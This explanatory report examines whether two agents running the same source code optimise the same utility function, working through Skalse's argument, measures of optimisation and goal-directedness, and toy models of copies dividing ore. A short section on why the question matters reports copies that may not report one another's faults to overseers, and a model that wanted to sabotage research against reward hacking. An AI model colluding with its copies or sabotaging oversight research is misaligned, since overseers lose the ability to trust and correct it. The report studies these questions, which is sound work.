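# Do two identical agents with the same source code necessarily optimise the same utility function?

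## The question and its terms

The question is whether two agents with the same source code necessarily optimise the same utility function. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Decision theorists usually describe a goal with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. When an agent is a computer program, copies of it can run in many places at once, and it is natural to suppose that they share a goal. Whether they must is a question in agent foundations, the field that tries to say exactly what goals, beliefs and decisions are for a system that is itself part of the world.

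In *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, posted on LessWrong on 10 July 2018, Joar Skalse argued that identical agents need not optimise the same utility function. He defines a utility function as a function from possible states of the world to real numbers. An agent optimises such a function when it is "pushing" its environment towards states that have higher values according to that function. He uses "source code" in its ordinary sense. In his example, two copies of an agent with a goal like "gain resources", in some intuitive sense, share an environment. The copies will push that environment towards different states, so by his definition they optimise different utility functions even though they run the same code.

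Suppose the environment holds ten units of ore. One copy works towards the state in which it has all ten and its twin has none, and the twin works towards the reverse. No single function from states of the world to numbers can rank each of those two states above the other.

Skalse says that the copies optimise different functions "in some sense". He grants that his notion of optimising is "not entirely unambiguous", but does not think the example needs a sharper one. It may need one, because the inference depends on what "pushing" means, and there are several possible tests of what an agent pushes towards. Skalse claims only that copies can differ, so a single sound example would be enough to show that identical code does not guarantee an identical utility function. It would not show how often copies differ.

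### Programs and the things that run them

*Source code* is the program an agent runs, as it is before it receives any input. For example, the file that installs a chess program is the same on every laptop. An *instance*, or copy, is one running of a program at one place in the world, so the chess program open on two laptops is one source code and two instances. Two instances can exist only if something in their surroundings differs. Chris van Merwijk made this point about simulated worlds in a comment under Skalse's post, saying that if the simulation did not call the program in different contexts, he could not see what it would mean to speak of different instances.

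*Input* is everything an instance receives after it starts, including observations, instructions and rewards (the scores a learning program learns from). The moves an opponent types into one laptop are input only to the instance on that laptop. *Wiring* is how an instance is connected to the world, that is, which parts its sensors read and which parts its actions affect. For example, two gates of a car park may run the same barrier software, but one instance watches and lifts the north barrier while the other watches and lifts the south barrier.

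The line between source code and input is partly a matter of choice, and that choice can determine whether two agents count as having the same source code. A program might, for example, start up, read a goal from an external drive and then pursue it. On the definitions above, the contents of the drive are input, so two such agents whose drives hold different goals share their source code but pursue different goals. Someone who counted the contents of the drive as part of the program would deny that the agents share their source code.

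Such distinctions would hardly arise for an agent outside the world that exchanged signals with it through a single channel. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties agents face because they are part of the environment they are trying to optimise. According to the survey, such an agent has to reason about itself as "just another physical system", whose parts can be modified and can work against each other. An instance is a physical system of this kind, running on a particular machine with particular cables leading out of it, and the source code need not mention either.

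### When two utility functions are the same

A utility function takes a state of the world and returns a real number. A standard example returns the number of paperclips in existence. A state of the world covers everything about the world, including who holds what, so the state in which the first copy has ten units of ore is different from the state in which the second copy has them.

The numbers themselves carry less information than they seem to. Two agents might both work to raise the world's output of steel, one of them counting in tonnes and the other in kilograms. Their functions return different numbers for every state in which there is any steel, and it would be silly to say that they have different goals. So the usual convention counts two utility functions *u* and *v* as the same when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

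*v*(*s*) = *a* · *u*(*s*) + *b* for every state *s*, with *a* > 0.

An agent that maximises expected utility ranks gambles by their average utility, weighting the utility of each possible state by its probability. If *v* = *a* · *u* + *b*, with *a* positive, then the average of *v* over any gamble is *a* times the average of *u*, plus *b*. The gamble with the higher average on *u* therefore also has the higher average on *v*, so no choice could distinguish an agent that maximises *u* from one that maximises *v*.

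Conversely, if *u* and *v* rank all gambles alike, and there is a best state and a worst one, then the two functions differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. We can rescale each function by a positive multiple and a constant so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1, which changes no ranking. For any other state, there is some probability *p* at which an agent with *u* would be indifferent between having that state for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best state with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The gamble's average utility is *p*, so *u* must give the state the value *p*. An agent with *v* ranks gambles the same way, so *v* also gives the state the value *p*. The rescaled functions are therefore the same.

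Two agents can agree about which states are better without having the same utility function. Suppose one agent values *n* paperclips at *n* and another values them at *n*². Both always prefer more paperclips to fewer, but they choose differently between six paperclips for certain and a coin toss between none and ten. The first agent values the six at 6 and the toss at 5 on average, so it takes the six. The second values the six at 36 and the toss at 50 on average, so it takes the toss. An agent that valued *n* paperclips at 3*n* + 7 would value the six at 25 and the toss at 22 on average, and would make the same choice as the first agent here and in every other case.

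In Skalse's example, the two copies' utility functions differ by more than a change of units. If the copies hold all ten units of ore between them, the second copy's holdings equal ten minus the first copy's. This is a multiple of the first copy's holdings plus a constant, but the multiple is −1, so the two functions rank outcomes in exactly opposite order.

### Indexical goals

Linguists and philosophers call a word *indexical* when what it refers to depends on who utters it, or where, or when, as with "I", "here" and "now". *Now*, a paper on indexical thought, summarises the classical treatment by the philosopher David Kaplan, in which an expression has a *character*, a function from contexts to contents. Applying that function to a particular context gives the *content*, the thing referred to. The character of "I" yields Ann when Ann speaks and Bob when Bob does. The character of a non-indexical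 expression is a constant function, with the same content in every context.

Goals can likewise be indexical or non-indexical. An *indexical goal*, such as "resources for me", has a target that depends on who, where or when the agent is. A *non-indexical goal*, such as "as many paperclips as possible", targets the same states of the world whichever agent holds it.

A goal can be indexical without containing a pronoun. The words "gain resources" do not specify who is to have the resources, and the two copies come into conflict only because readers naturally assume "for oneself". If Skalse had written "increase the total stock of resources", his copies could have worked side by side. The commenters Robert Miles and Vaniver attribute the conflict to this self-reference. A goal is a borderline case if its "me" covers every instance of the program that holds it. All the copies then share the same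 target, but the target still depends on who holds the goal, since a different program would aim at something else.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When two shoppers reach for the last loaf on the shelf, one could say that they want the same thing, since both want the loaf, or that they want opposite things, since each wants the other to go without. Ordinary speech allows both. For agents with the same source code there are three separate questions to ask:

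- Do the copies act alike?
- Do they want the same thing in their own terms, so that one description of the goal, "me" and "here" included, fits both?
- Do they push the world the same way, towards the same states?

The answers can differ from one another in most of the possible combinations. Skalse's two copies may send identical commands to identical robot arms, and "resources for me" describes the goal of each, yet they push the world in opposite directions. Two copies of a paperclip maker, one in a mine and the other at a wire press, act quite differently but push towards the same states. A commenter called philh was describing this combination when he said that another pair of identical agents would, by Skalse's definitions, be optimising the same function "just by taking different actions". The remaining mismatch needs a slightly contrived case, in which one copy of an assistant program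 is instructed to "help Ann", another is instructed to "help whoever is typing", and Ann is at both keyboards. The goals differ in the copies' own terms, but both copies push the world in the direction she wants for as long as she keeps typing.

Under Skalse's definition of optimising, the third question is the relevant one, because his utility functions take only states of the world as input. Much of the disagreement about his conclusion is over whether the second question better captures what "optimising the same utility function" means.

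### Why it matters

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a comment on the post why he should care about the result. Nobody replied there, but there are at least two reasons to care.

If Skalse is right, an agent's preferences are only partly a property of its source code, or a way of looking at that code, so even someone who inspected the code and understood it completely might not fully know what the agent was after. For example, someone who found the goal of gaining resources in a trading program would know what kind of thing every copy was going to do. But she could not tell whose account a given copy would add money to until she knew where that copy was running and what it was connected to.

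The other reason concerns cooperation, because people often imagine many advanced programs working together. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman considered programs that emulate human brains closely enough to replace human labour almost everywhere. These programs would be easy to copy, and he examined evolutionary pressures that would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. When an emulation that cares about its own survival is copied, each copy cares about its own survival, and neither has an obvious motive to shut down for the other's sake. If a shared origin were enough to give all the copies one goal, those pressures would have little effect. Shulman's copies also diverge after copying, though, so they differ in experience as well as in position.

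*What goals will AIs have?* describes a scenario in which 200,000 copies of an imagined system, Agent-3, form what is in effect a corporation, which does AI research and helps secure its own datacentres. The company might ask one copy to check another's work. If all the copies pursue the same outcome, the checker has little reason to report a fault that serves that outcome. If each copy pursues its own success, they may well report one another, and they may also fight over computing time. Copies with different utility functions could still cooperate by striking bargains, and someone replying to Skalse argued that very intelligent copies would merge their goals before they had observed anything. But we would need to explain why such copies cooperated, whereas a common goal would itself be a reason to cooperate.

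Which of these pictures fits trained AI systems is partly an empirical question. Alex Meinke, commenting on an argument that training gives such systems indexical goals, found it plausible that training several agents together has this effect. But he expected another kind of training to be more common, in which a system delegates parts of its task to further instances of itself, or has to stay coherent while repeatedly condensing the record of its own work. He thought this would have the opposite effect, because it gives the system an incentive to identify with its other instances. He also cited an experiment with a model that had learned to value reward. Meinke wrote that the model wanted to sabotage research against reward hacking (the practice of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) so that its future instances could get reward easily. He called the result mild evidence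 that the goal was at least partly non-indexical, though it would fit equally well with an indexical goal whose "me" included the later instances.

This report applies the question to five cases. In the first, which is Skalse's own, two copies of a program each gather resources for themselves from a common stock. In the second, two identical controllers read different sensors and apply the same rule to different parts of the world. In the third, two copies of a program learn different facts or take instructions from different people. In the fourth, a single trained network plays both sides of a zero-sum game. In the fifth, copies that do not yet know which copy they are choose a policy that each will follow whichever copy it turns out to be.

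## What it means to optimise a utility function

Skalse's definition of optimising depends on the word "pushing", and we can find out what an agent pushes towards in several ways. These are easiest to compare using an agent that has no twin to compete with. Imagine a machine, the gatherer, that carries ore from a field to a store. The field starts with ten units of ore, and by evening all ten are in the store. Most people would say that the gatherer is optimising the amount of ore in its store, and a good test of optimising should explain why that description is better than the alternatives.

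### Fit to behaviour

One test is whether the agent's behaviour maximises the function. Let *n* be the number of units of ore in the store. The function *u*(*n*) = *n* passes, because the gatherer stored ten units, the most possible in this field. But functions that have nothing to do with ore also pass. A constant function, such as one that gives every state the value 5, is at its maximum whatever the gatherer does. A function constructed afterwards to return 1 for the actual history of the world and 0 for every other history is also at its maximum. We could construct functions of both kinds just as easily for a gatherer that spent the day spinning on the spot.

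Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gave the general version of this point. He was answering the idea that theorems about rational choice show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. By those theorems, an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Shah replied that any behaviour whatever does so. Take any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action *a* after every history *h* of observations and earlier actions, and define

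*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy picks *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to any other, because it scores 1 at every step and no other policy can do better. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that rewards each twitch. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restated the point with an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Ronny Fernandez, in a comment post on Shah's essay (2019), considered a function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of a thing's behaviour and 0 to any others, and even a stone maximises a function like that.

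If an agent optimised every utility function that fit its behaviour, any two agents, related or not, would trivially optimise the same function, because a constant function fits any behaviour. They would also optimise many different functions.

Skalse's utility functions take only states of the world as input, so they exclude Shah's *U*, which depends on actions and histories. This restriction helps somewhat. Suppose the gatherer moves a unit of ore into the store, moves it back to the field the next day, and repeats this forever. A function of histories can reward every move. But a function of states would have to value "unit in store" above "unit in field" to favour the moves in, and below it to favour the moves out. It therefore fits the behaviour only if it values the two equally, so the gatherer's circling no longer counts as pursuing anything.

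Restricting utility functions to states of the world still allows the constant function, and a function that returns 1 for whichever state the gatherer ends up in. States also include clocks, diaries and tracks in the mud. If a state contains enough detail to reveal what happened earlier, a function of states can do almost everything that a function of histories can. The restriction rules out the most when we describe states coarsely, for example by listing only where the ore is, but what it rules out then depends largely on what we chose to list.

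### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that compares what happened with what would have been likely in the absence of any optimising. We rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the share that are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

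Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the agent has hit a target half the size. The gatherer could have ended the day with anywhere from zero to ten units, so there were eleven possible outcomes. If we treat them as equally likely, only one in eleven is as good as having all ten, so the gatherer's optimisation power is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If it had ended with nine units, its optimisation power would have been about 2.5 bits.

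This measure rules out the constant function, which makes every outcome equally good, so that the share is 1 and the optimisation power is zero. It does not rule out the function that returns 1 for exactly what happened, since only one outcome in eleven is that good, which again gives 3.5 bits. Yudkowsky saw the difficulty. If a coin lands thirty times in some random-looking sequence, we need a reason to deny that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. His answer was that a supposed goal has to shorten our description of events, including future ones. Specifying the sequence as somebody's goal takes thirty bits, which is as long as describing the sequence itself. "Ore in the store" is a short description, and it also lets us predict what the gatherer will do tomorrow. Fernandez answered Shah similarly. He accepted Shah's argument as sound, but thought that the interesting systems were those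 whose behaviour we can predict efficiently by treating them as maximisers.

The number of bits depends heavily on how likely we think the outcome would be without optimisation. Suppose that, if the gatherer did nothing, the wind would blow each unit into the store with probability one half, independently of the others. All ten would then arrive with probability 1/1024, so collecting all ten would count for 10 bits. If the store stood at the foot of a slope, with an even chance that all the ore would roll into it, collecting the same ten units would count for 1 bit. If the ore would certainly have stayed where it was, the probability would be zero and the measure would have no finite value. The same would be true for collecting a single unit, so the measure could not distinguish a gatherer that collected ten units from one that collected only one.

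*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 LessWrong post, explicitly assumes a baseline distribution over outcomes, which can be read as our beliefs about what will happen if we do not act. One commenter replied that finding this distribution is "the entire problem, basically", because we would already need to know which results are hard to get. The commenter also imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first earns vastly more bits of optimisation.

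Yudkowsky's measure also uses only the order of outcomes. An agent that values *n* units at *n* and one that values them at *n*² get the same score for every outcome, although they choose differently between gambles. The 2023 post looks for a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, and that does not change when we multiply the utilities by a positive number or add a constant. Measuring every utility from the worst outcome meets both requirements, but the result depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

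### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) looked at how robust a process is instead of how improbable its result is. An *optimizing system*, in his sense, tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley is a simple case, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them while they are in motion changes where they come to rest.

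The gatherer, its store and its field form an optimizing system. In the target configurations, all ten units of ore are in the store. The basin contains every configuration in which the gatherer works and can reach the ore. If someone throws three units back into the field, the gatherer fetches them again.

Flint's test is good at ruling out utility functions made to fit an agent's behaviour. The gatherer's final state includes the exact way the ten units of ore are stacked. If someone disturbs the ore at noon, the stacking will change and the gatherer will not restore it, so that arrangement is not a target. A constant function does not describe a target either, because its "target" would be the entire basin. Flint uses this kind of reasoning to explain why a bottle cap is not an optimiser, although it keeps water in a bottle. The configurations with the water inside form both the target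 and the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

The most important objection for identical agents is that Flint's proposal leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering Agents*). Flint does mention that in some systems a tiny change produces a new target. For example, altering a few memory cells in a robot may lead it to move a vase to a different place. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this is enough to find the agent, because changing almost anything in a system changes the outcome. Moving the gatherer's store would also change where the ore ends up, but the store is not an agent.

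Flint thinks it is a mistake to assume that every optimizing system divides into something that optimises and something that it optimises. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers when someone cuts off a branch, but no part of it optimises the rest. He compares asking whether a person's liver is the part that optimises their income to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

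That seems right about trees, but it makes his definition hard to use when two agents share a world. If two gatherers compete for ten units and always end up with five each, the field as a whole has an even split as its target, even if neither gatherer is trying to produce one. To ask what each gatherer is pushing towards, we have to be able to separate its contribution from everything else in the field.

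### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

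Their standard example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

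and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. So it goes right. This choice alone does not show that the mouse cares about cheese, since it might simply like going right.

The test distinguishes between variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and the *mechanisms* behind them, the rules by which each variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The experimenter changes one of the other mechanisms, holds the others fixed, and sees whether the decision rule changes. If the cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has had enough trials to find out, a mouse that wants cheese will go left. It will also switch sides if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

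The mouse adapts both to changes in where the cheese is and to changes in how its choice affects its position. To find out which of these things it values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse adapts to changes in it anyway, so it values the cheese for its own sake. The experimenter must also check that the decision rule adapts because of what the choice brings about. If it does, the adapting should stop once the choice no longer has any effects.

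Variables that pass these checks fall into groups, each containing some decisions and the outcomes those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues treat each group as a separate agent, which is what we need when there is more than one agent.

Suppose someone reverses the conveyor belt at the entrance to the store, so that loading ore onto it takes ore out of the store. If the gatherer finds out and stops loading, it was loading ore because of where the ore went. If it keeps loading, its behaviour is better described as a habit. If the gatherer burns ore as fuel, we can also give it unlimited fuel and see whether it still tries to fill the store.

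The mathematical guarantee behind this procedure requires strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Many systems do not respond at all. If someone replaced the heater that a thermostat controls with a cooler, the thermostat would keep operating as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, they count most trained policies in reinforcement learning, the method of training a system with rewards, as agents only when combined with the training process, because the policy is fixed after training but the training process would have adapted.

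Two copies of a fixed program come from the same creation process, and the designers could not have adapted the program for one copy alone without giving the copies different source code. If we attribute goals to the creation process, we will probably find only one source of goals, even though two instances are acting on the world. To find out what each instance pushes towards, we have to test the instances themselves, even when neither can adapt.

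### Degrees of goal-directedness

The mouse test gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures roughly how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it favours higher values of a given function than by supposing that it chooses at random. If we expected the gatherer to choose at random how many units to collect, we would give ten a probability of 1/11, whereas if we supposed that it strongly preferred more ore, we would give ten a probability close to 1. The improvement is about log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits, the same as before, although the comparison is now with random choices rather than with what would have happened to the ore.

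MacDermott and colleagues proved that rescaling the utility function does not change the measure, and that the measure is zero for anything the system cannot influence. For example, supposing that the gatherer wants rain does not help us predict its behaviour. They also address the trivial functions by letting the user measure goal-directedness with respect to variables that exclude the system's own actions. This rules out functions that reward each action simply for being taken. It is the same restriction to states of the world, and it also depends on someone's choice of variables.

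A successor separates how hard a system tries from how able it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the system is capable of − random performance).

If our gatherer collects seven units when it could collect nine, and acting at random would yield five on average, its score is (7 − 5)/(9 − 5), or one half. Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' capability by testing them on parts of a task separately, such as judging the height of a toy block from noisy measurements, and then gave them the whole task of building towers. Most of the eight models they tested in March and April 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. But the experimenters chose the task and how to score it, so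 the results measure how fully a model pursued a given goal, not which goal it had.

### Many functions behind the same behaviour

Many functions usually remain after we exclude the trivial ones. In the gatherer's field, *n*, *n*² and 3*n* + 7 are all highest at ten units, as is a function that returns 1 for a full store and 0 for anything less. An agent that maximised any of these would collect all ten units every time, so watching it do so a thousand times would not help us choose between them.

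Four years after his post on identical agents, Skalse returned to this problem with several co-authors in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022). They studied attempts to infer a reward function from data such as expert demonstrations. A reward function scores an agent at each step, and the agent tries to get a high total. They note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited, and they call the reward function *partially identifiable* in such cases. They worked out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data, and how much it matters for the intended use of the result.

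Some of the ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out. Suppose the gatherer gets 5 points for stepping into the shade and loses 5 points for stepping out of it, and its day always begins and ends in the sun. These rewards add up to zero on every route, so the gatherer would behave exactly as it would without them, even though a list of its rewards would suggest that it cared about shade.

More varied experiments narrow down the possibilities. For example, offering the gatherer gambles over ore would distinguish *n* from *n*², as gambles over paperclips did. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. However, the agent must be an optimal maximiser and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer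 must be able to see everything relevant. The 2026 paper says these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and looks for traces of goals inside the models instead.

More than one utility function can fit the same agent, so finding different functions for two agents does not show that they have different goals. One observer may assign *n* to the first copy and another may assign *n*² to its twin, even though either function fits both.

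### Replacing an instance by an idle one

Caspar Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asked how one could tell what an unfamiliar object in a purely physical world wants. He suggests placing it in different environments and seeing which functions it increases. We should discount functions that would have increased anyway. Entropy, for example, goes up in almost any environment, so the fact that it goes up around a particular object is no sign that the object wants it to. We should also be suspicious of very complicated functions. Oesterheld combines these considerations using Bayes' theorem, which makes a utility function *u* more probable as the goal of an object *s* when someone who wanted to maximise *u* would have been likely to choose *s*:

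*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) · *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*).

The prior probability *P*(*u*) is lower for more complicated functions, so it counts against those made to fit.

Oesterheld specifies in a footnote that the description of *s* includes the time at which the object exists. Without this, he says, identical objects at different times would have identical utility functions over the whole history of the world. An object then couldn't have preferences about its own happiness without having the same preferences about the happiness of every identical object that ever existed in the same place. For him, then, the object's physical make-up alone does not determine its utility function.

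For the five cases, a simpler test will do. Replace an instance by an idle one, which has the same body in the same place but issues no commands. Leave everything else running, including any other instances, and let them react as they normally would. Then compare the average value of a function *u* with and without the instance at work:

Δ(*u*) = average of *u* with the instance running − average of *u* with the idle one.

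If Δ(*u*) is positive, the function falls when the instance stops working. Now vary the circumstances and see which functions continue to fall. In the gatherer's field, with an empty store to begin with, the results look like this:

| Function | Ten units in the field | Four units in the field | Ten units, with matting over the mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the store | falls by 10 | falls by 4 | falls by 10 |
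| 1 if the store holds exactly ten units, otherwise 0 | falls by 1 | no change | falls by 1 |
| Number of tracks in the mud | falls | falls | no change |
| Constant | no change | no change | no change |

The tracks show why varying the circumstances is necessary. The gatherer leaves tracks whenever it works on bare ground, so a single comparison could not distinguish this side effect from a goal. When matting covers the mud, the gatherer doesn't look for somewhere else to leave tracks. Varying the circumstances also reveals goals that would otherwise go unnoticed. A working thermostat has no more effect on a room's temperature than an idle one on a mild day, but it does on a cold night.

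Unlike the mouse test, this test does not require an instance to learn that its actions have new consequences, so we can apply it to a fixed program. However, a function may survive only because we have not thought of the circumstances that would eliminate it. We also have to choose what counts as idle, just as Yudkowsky's measure requires a baseline. Because *n*² falls whenever *n* does, the test shows the direction in which an instance pushes but not its exact utility function.

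When there are two copies, we can idle each in turn. If some function falls when one copy is idle and rises when the other is, that function is not their common goal, but they may still share another. In the earlier example of two copies of a paperclip maker, one is in a mine and the other is at a wire press. The stock of raw iron falls if we idle the copy in the mine and rises if we idle the copy at the press. The number of paperclips, which both copies are working to increase, falls in both cases. To show that two copies have no common goal, we have to look for a function that falls whichever copy we idle, in all the circumstances we try, and fail to find one.

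## Two copies that gather resources for themselves

Skalse described his two copies in three sentences, without saying what their shared environment contained or how they acted on it. A toy model can supply these details. Two copies of one program, A and B, sit at a table with ten units of ore on it. Each moves units to its own tray, at the same speed, until the table is empty. The state of the world is the pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the number of units on A's tray and *b* is the number on B's.

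To find out what each copy pushes towards, we replace it by an idle one and let the other carry on:

| | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies work | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A is idle | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B is idle | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A's work raises *a* by 5, lowers *b* by 5 and leaves the total unchanged. B's work raises *b*, lowers *a* and also leaves the total unchanged.

The copies might share a less obvious goal, such as an even split, but that goal doesn't fit every starting position. When both trays start empty, the smaller holding is 5 if both copies work and 0 if either is idle, so each copy's work makes the split more even. Suppose instead that A starts with four units on its tray and there are six on the table. If both copies work, they finish at (7, 3). If A is idle, B takes all six and they finish at (4, 6), so A's work makes the split less even.

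A similar head start rules out every other function of the final holdings. If A starts with three units on its tray and six are on the table, the copies finish at (6, 3) if both work and at (3, 6) if A is idle, so any function that A pushes upwards must have a higher value at (6, 3). If B has the head start instead, they finish at (3, 6) if both work and at (6, 3) if B is idle, so any function that B pushes upwards must have a higher value at (3, 6). No function can meet both conditions. The total *a* + *b* avoids the contradiction because it is equal in the two states, but that also means neither copy affects it here.

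### Own holdings or a lead over the twin

The model shows that A and B push in different directions, but it does not show exactly what A is after. A might want as much ore as possible for itself, or it might want to be as far ahead of B as possible. When the copies divide ten units between them, *b* = 10 − *a*, so

*a* − *b* = 2*a* − 10.

This is a positive multiple of *a* plus a constant, so at this table the two goals lead to the same choices. So do many others. If A maximises *a* − *k* · *b*, where *k* measures how much it minds B's having ore, then

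*a* − *k* · *b* = (1 + *k*) · *a* − 10*k*,

and A will take ore as fast as it can for any *k* greater than −1. Even a copy with *k* = −½, which counts each of B's units as half as good as one of its own, would grab as eagerly as a spiteful one.

To distinguish these goals we need a way to change one holding without changing the other by the same amount. Suppose the program can weigh up offers, and we make A one of two offers once the copies have reached (5, 5):

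| Offer to A | New state | If A maximises *a* | If A maximises *a* − *b* | If A maximises *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy one of B's units at a cost of half a unit of A's own | (4.5, 4) | refuses (5 to 4.5) | accepts (0 to 0.5) | refuses (10 to 8.5) |
| Give up one unit so that B gains two | (4, 7) | refuses (5 to 4) | refuses (0 to −3) | accepts (10 to 11) |

We can estimate *k* by varying how many of its own units A must give up to destroy one of B's, since A will give up at most *k*. That number must be above zero, because at zero a copy that cared only about *a* would have no reason to accept or refuse. The table must also be empty, because while ore remains, a copy that cared only about *a* might disable B to leave more for itself. A program that could only pick things up and couldn't respond to offers would appear to refuse both, but this would not be evidence about its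 goal.

Experimenters have made people similar offers. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, let subjects give up some of their own money to "burn" other subjects' money, and most did. When the price of burning rose, the amount they burned mostly fell by a smaller percentage. Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, had pairs of players decide simultaneously how much of each other's money to destroy. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions even when they had no reason to fear retaliation. People may burn money because they resent being behind, rather than because they want to be ahead. The toy model removes that motive because A and B hold the same amount when the offer arrives.

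These results show that the difference between *a* and *a* − *b* matters in practice, though they concern people and we can't infer from them what a gathering program would do. The experiment in *Cooperation and Competitive Goals* first sorted players by their choices into those seeking their own gain and those seeking a relative gain. It used mixed-motive games, in which players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Both kinds of player would have made the same choices in a game of pure conflict, like the division of ten units.

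It doesn't matter for Skalse's purposes which of the two goals A has, because the copies' utility functions differ either way. If A maximises *a*, B maximises *b*, and if A maximises *a* − *b*, B maximises *b* − *a*.

### Scarcity and abundance

If the table instead holds twenty units and we stop the copies when each has had time to take five, together they again reach (5, 5). With A idle the result is (0, 5), and with B idle it is (5, 0). Each copy's presence therefore raises the total from 5 to 10 without reducing what the other gets. The behaviour in this room alone is consistent with both copies maximising *a* + *b*.

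In an intermediate case with eight units and the same time limit, each copy gets four units, whereas either would get five alone. Adding A therefore raises the total by three units and leaves B with one fewer.

Under Skalse's definition, we can say that the copies in the room with twenty units optimise the same function and differ only in what they would do if ore were scarce. If optimising means pushing a quantity upwards in the agent's actual environment, both copies in that room optimise *a* + *b*.

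Kant took a different view of a similar case in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He denied that the desire for happiness could be a universal practical law merely because everyone has it. He argued that each person wills their own private welfare, which may happen to fit with the equally selfish purposes of others but can't be relied on to do so. He compared this to King Francis I of France pledging to wish for whatever the Emperor Charles V wished for, when both wanted Milan. On Kant's view, plenty of ore would make the copies' purposes compatible without making them the same.

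Kant's view is better here, because a utility function ranks all possible states, including those that never come about. The function *a* ranks (6, 4) above (4, 6) and the function *b* ranks it below, however much ore there is. Even in the room with twenty units, where ore isn't scarce, A will refuse to give up one unit so that B can gain two if it maximises *a*, whereas a copy that maximised *a* + *b* would agree.

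In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) likewise count two reward functions as equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states. They describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square on the way, *y*, is slightly rewarding too. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze. If an experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* at most four, and the agent now goes to *y*, we learn that *y* was rewarding. It would be odd to say that the agent started to like *y* when the walls moved, and just as odd to say that A and B acquire different goals when the ore runs short.

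Attributing goals this way makes them harder to discover. Skalse and colleagues studied what happens when someone infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another where actions have different results. They proved that, for many kinds of data, the inferred function can take practically any values wherever the results have changed. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. Someone who inferred *a* + *b* from the room with twenty units would have made no mistake about the data, but would expect the copies to get along in the room with ten.

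According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), observing an agent in two environments is typically enough to identify its reward function. But the environments have to differ in the right way. If we watched A in a room with ten units of ore and then in one with twenty, we could not tell whether it was maximising *a* or *a* − *b*, because with either goal it would take ore as fast as it could in both rooms.

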